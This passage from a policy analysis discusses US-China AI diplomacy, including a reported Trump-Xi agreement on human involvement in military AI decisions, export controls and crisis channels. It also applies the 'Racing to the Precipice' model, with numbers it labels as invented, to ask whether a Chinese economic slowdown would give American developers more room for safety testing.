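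The difference between the American and Chinese versions of the military AI agreement matters more. The American version comes from a television interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. The Chinese wording comes from *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), by the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the commitment would work. An officer could be "involved" by checking each target, or by approving a list of hundreds without looking at them.

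The United States and China have suspended some export controls in exchange for each other's concessions, but not controls on AI chips. When China suspended its new rare earth controls in late 2025, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Rare earths were still on the agenda in September 2026, when the White House wanted shipments to return to "appropriate levels". Washington tightened its AI chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the chip dispute remained unresolved.

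The talks are well documented, but there is no evidence that either country has limited its AI development in return for anything. It is also unclear whether economic weakness led China to negotiate. China had already agreed to AI talks with the Biden administration in 2023, and in 2024 the two countries agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China's control over rare earths is also a source of strength. The slowdown probably matters through trade, because a country that depends on exports for growth has more to lose if the truce ends.

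The new incident channel will help only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If Fravel is right, Beijing could be least willing to answer when it feels weak and thinks Washington is taking advantage.

### What would a Chinese slowdown do to safety testing?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how a race between two teams to build a powerful AI system affects safety. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system would not cause a disaster. Safety takes time, so the team with the higher capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility between the teams.

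Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ, and both teams know it. The rival can win only by lowering its safety to just under *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The rival has no reason to cut corners as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), so the safest level the leader can afford is:

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

The numbers below are invented, with the United States as the leader:

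| Situation | Lead Δ | Hostility *e* | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| China falls behind | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| China falls behind and hostility rises | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Same lead, but talks reduce hostility | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

In the model, a weaker China gives the leading country more room for safety, but greater hostility can remove more than half of that gain. Better relations help more than a larger lead in this example. The model treats each country as a single team and is not evidence about real governments.

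American companies also race each other. Suppose the leading company is one month ahead of its closest American rival and three months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If it delays a release for more testing, it loses its lead after a month, even if the Chinese lag doubles to six months. If Washington required all American companies to do the extra testing, the leader could delay for up to three months without falling behind China, or up to six if the lag doubled. A weaker China would therefore allow more time for testing mainly if Washington required every American company to test for longer.

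### How might Washington respond?

If American officials believed that China was stalling, they might tighten controls, become complacent or feel less pressure to hurry. None of the historical studies covers how these responses would affect AI safety, so any conclusion about that is inference.

Less pressure would make a testing rule easier to pass, but the effect on shared limits is harder to predict. Washington could accept limits with less risk, but it might also see no need to offer a weaker rival anything. China would have more reason to want limits that kept the gap from growing, but it would have less to offer in return.

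Beckley describes the competition as a "decade-long sprint" and recommends restricting China's access to semiconductors and AI chips, though he opposes a complete technology embargo. Tighter controls could lengthen the American lead, but officials who think they are in a sprint are unlikely to use the extra time for testing. Unless Washington offered to relax them in exchange, the controls could also make China less willing to accept limits on computing power, because such limits would lock in its disadvantage. Fravel warns that more pressure on a troubled China could easily backfire.

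Hass argues that treating China as a power at its peak could lead US officials to overreact, reading every Chinese move as preparation for war, and then to become complacent, assuming the United States will lead comfortably once the dangerous years have passed. In AI, complacent officials might leave companies plenty of time for testing but give them no reason to use it. They might also pay less attention to Chinese models just when Chinese developers short of money had a reason to cut their own testing. Many of those models have open weights, so a dangerous one could spread to users in the United States even if the Chinese economy was weak.
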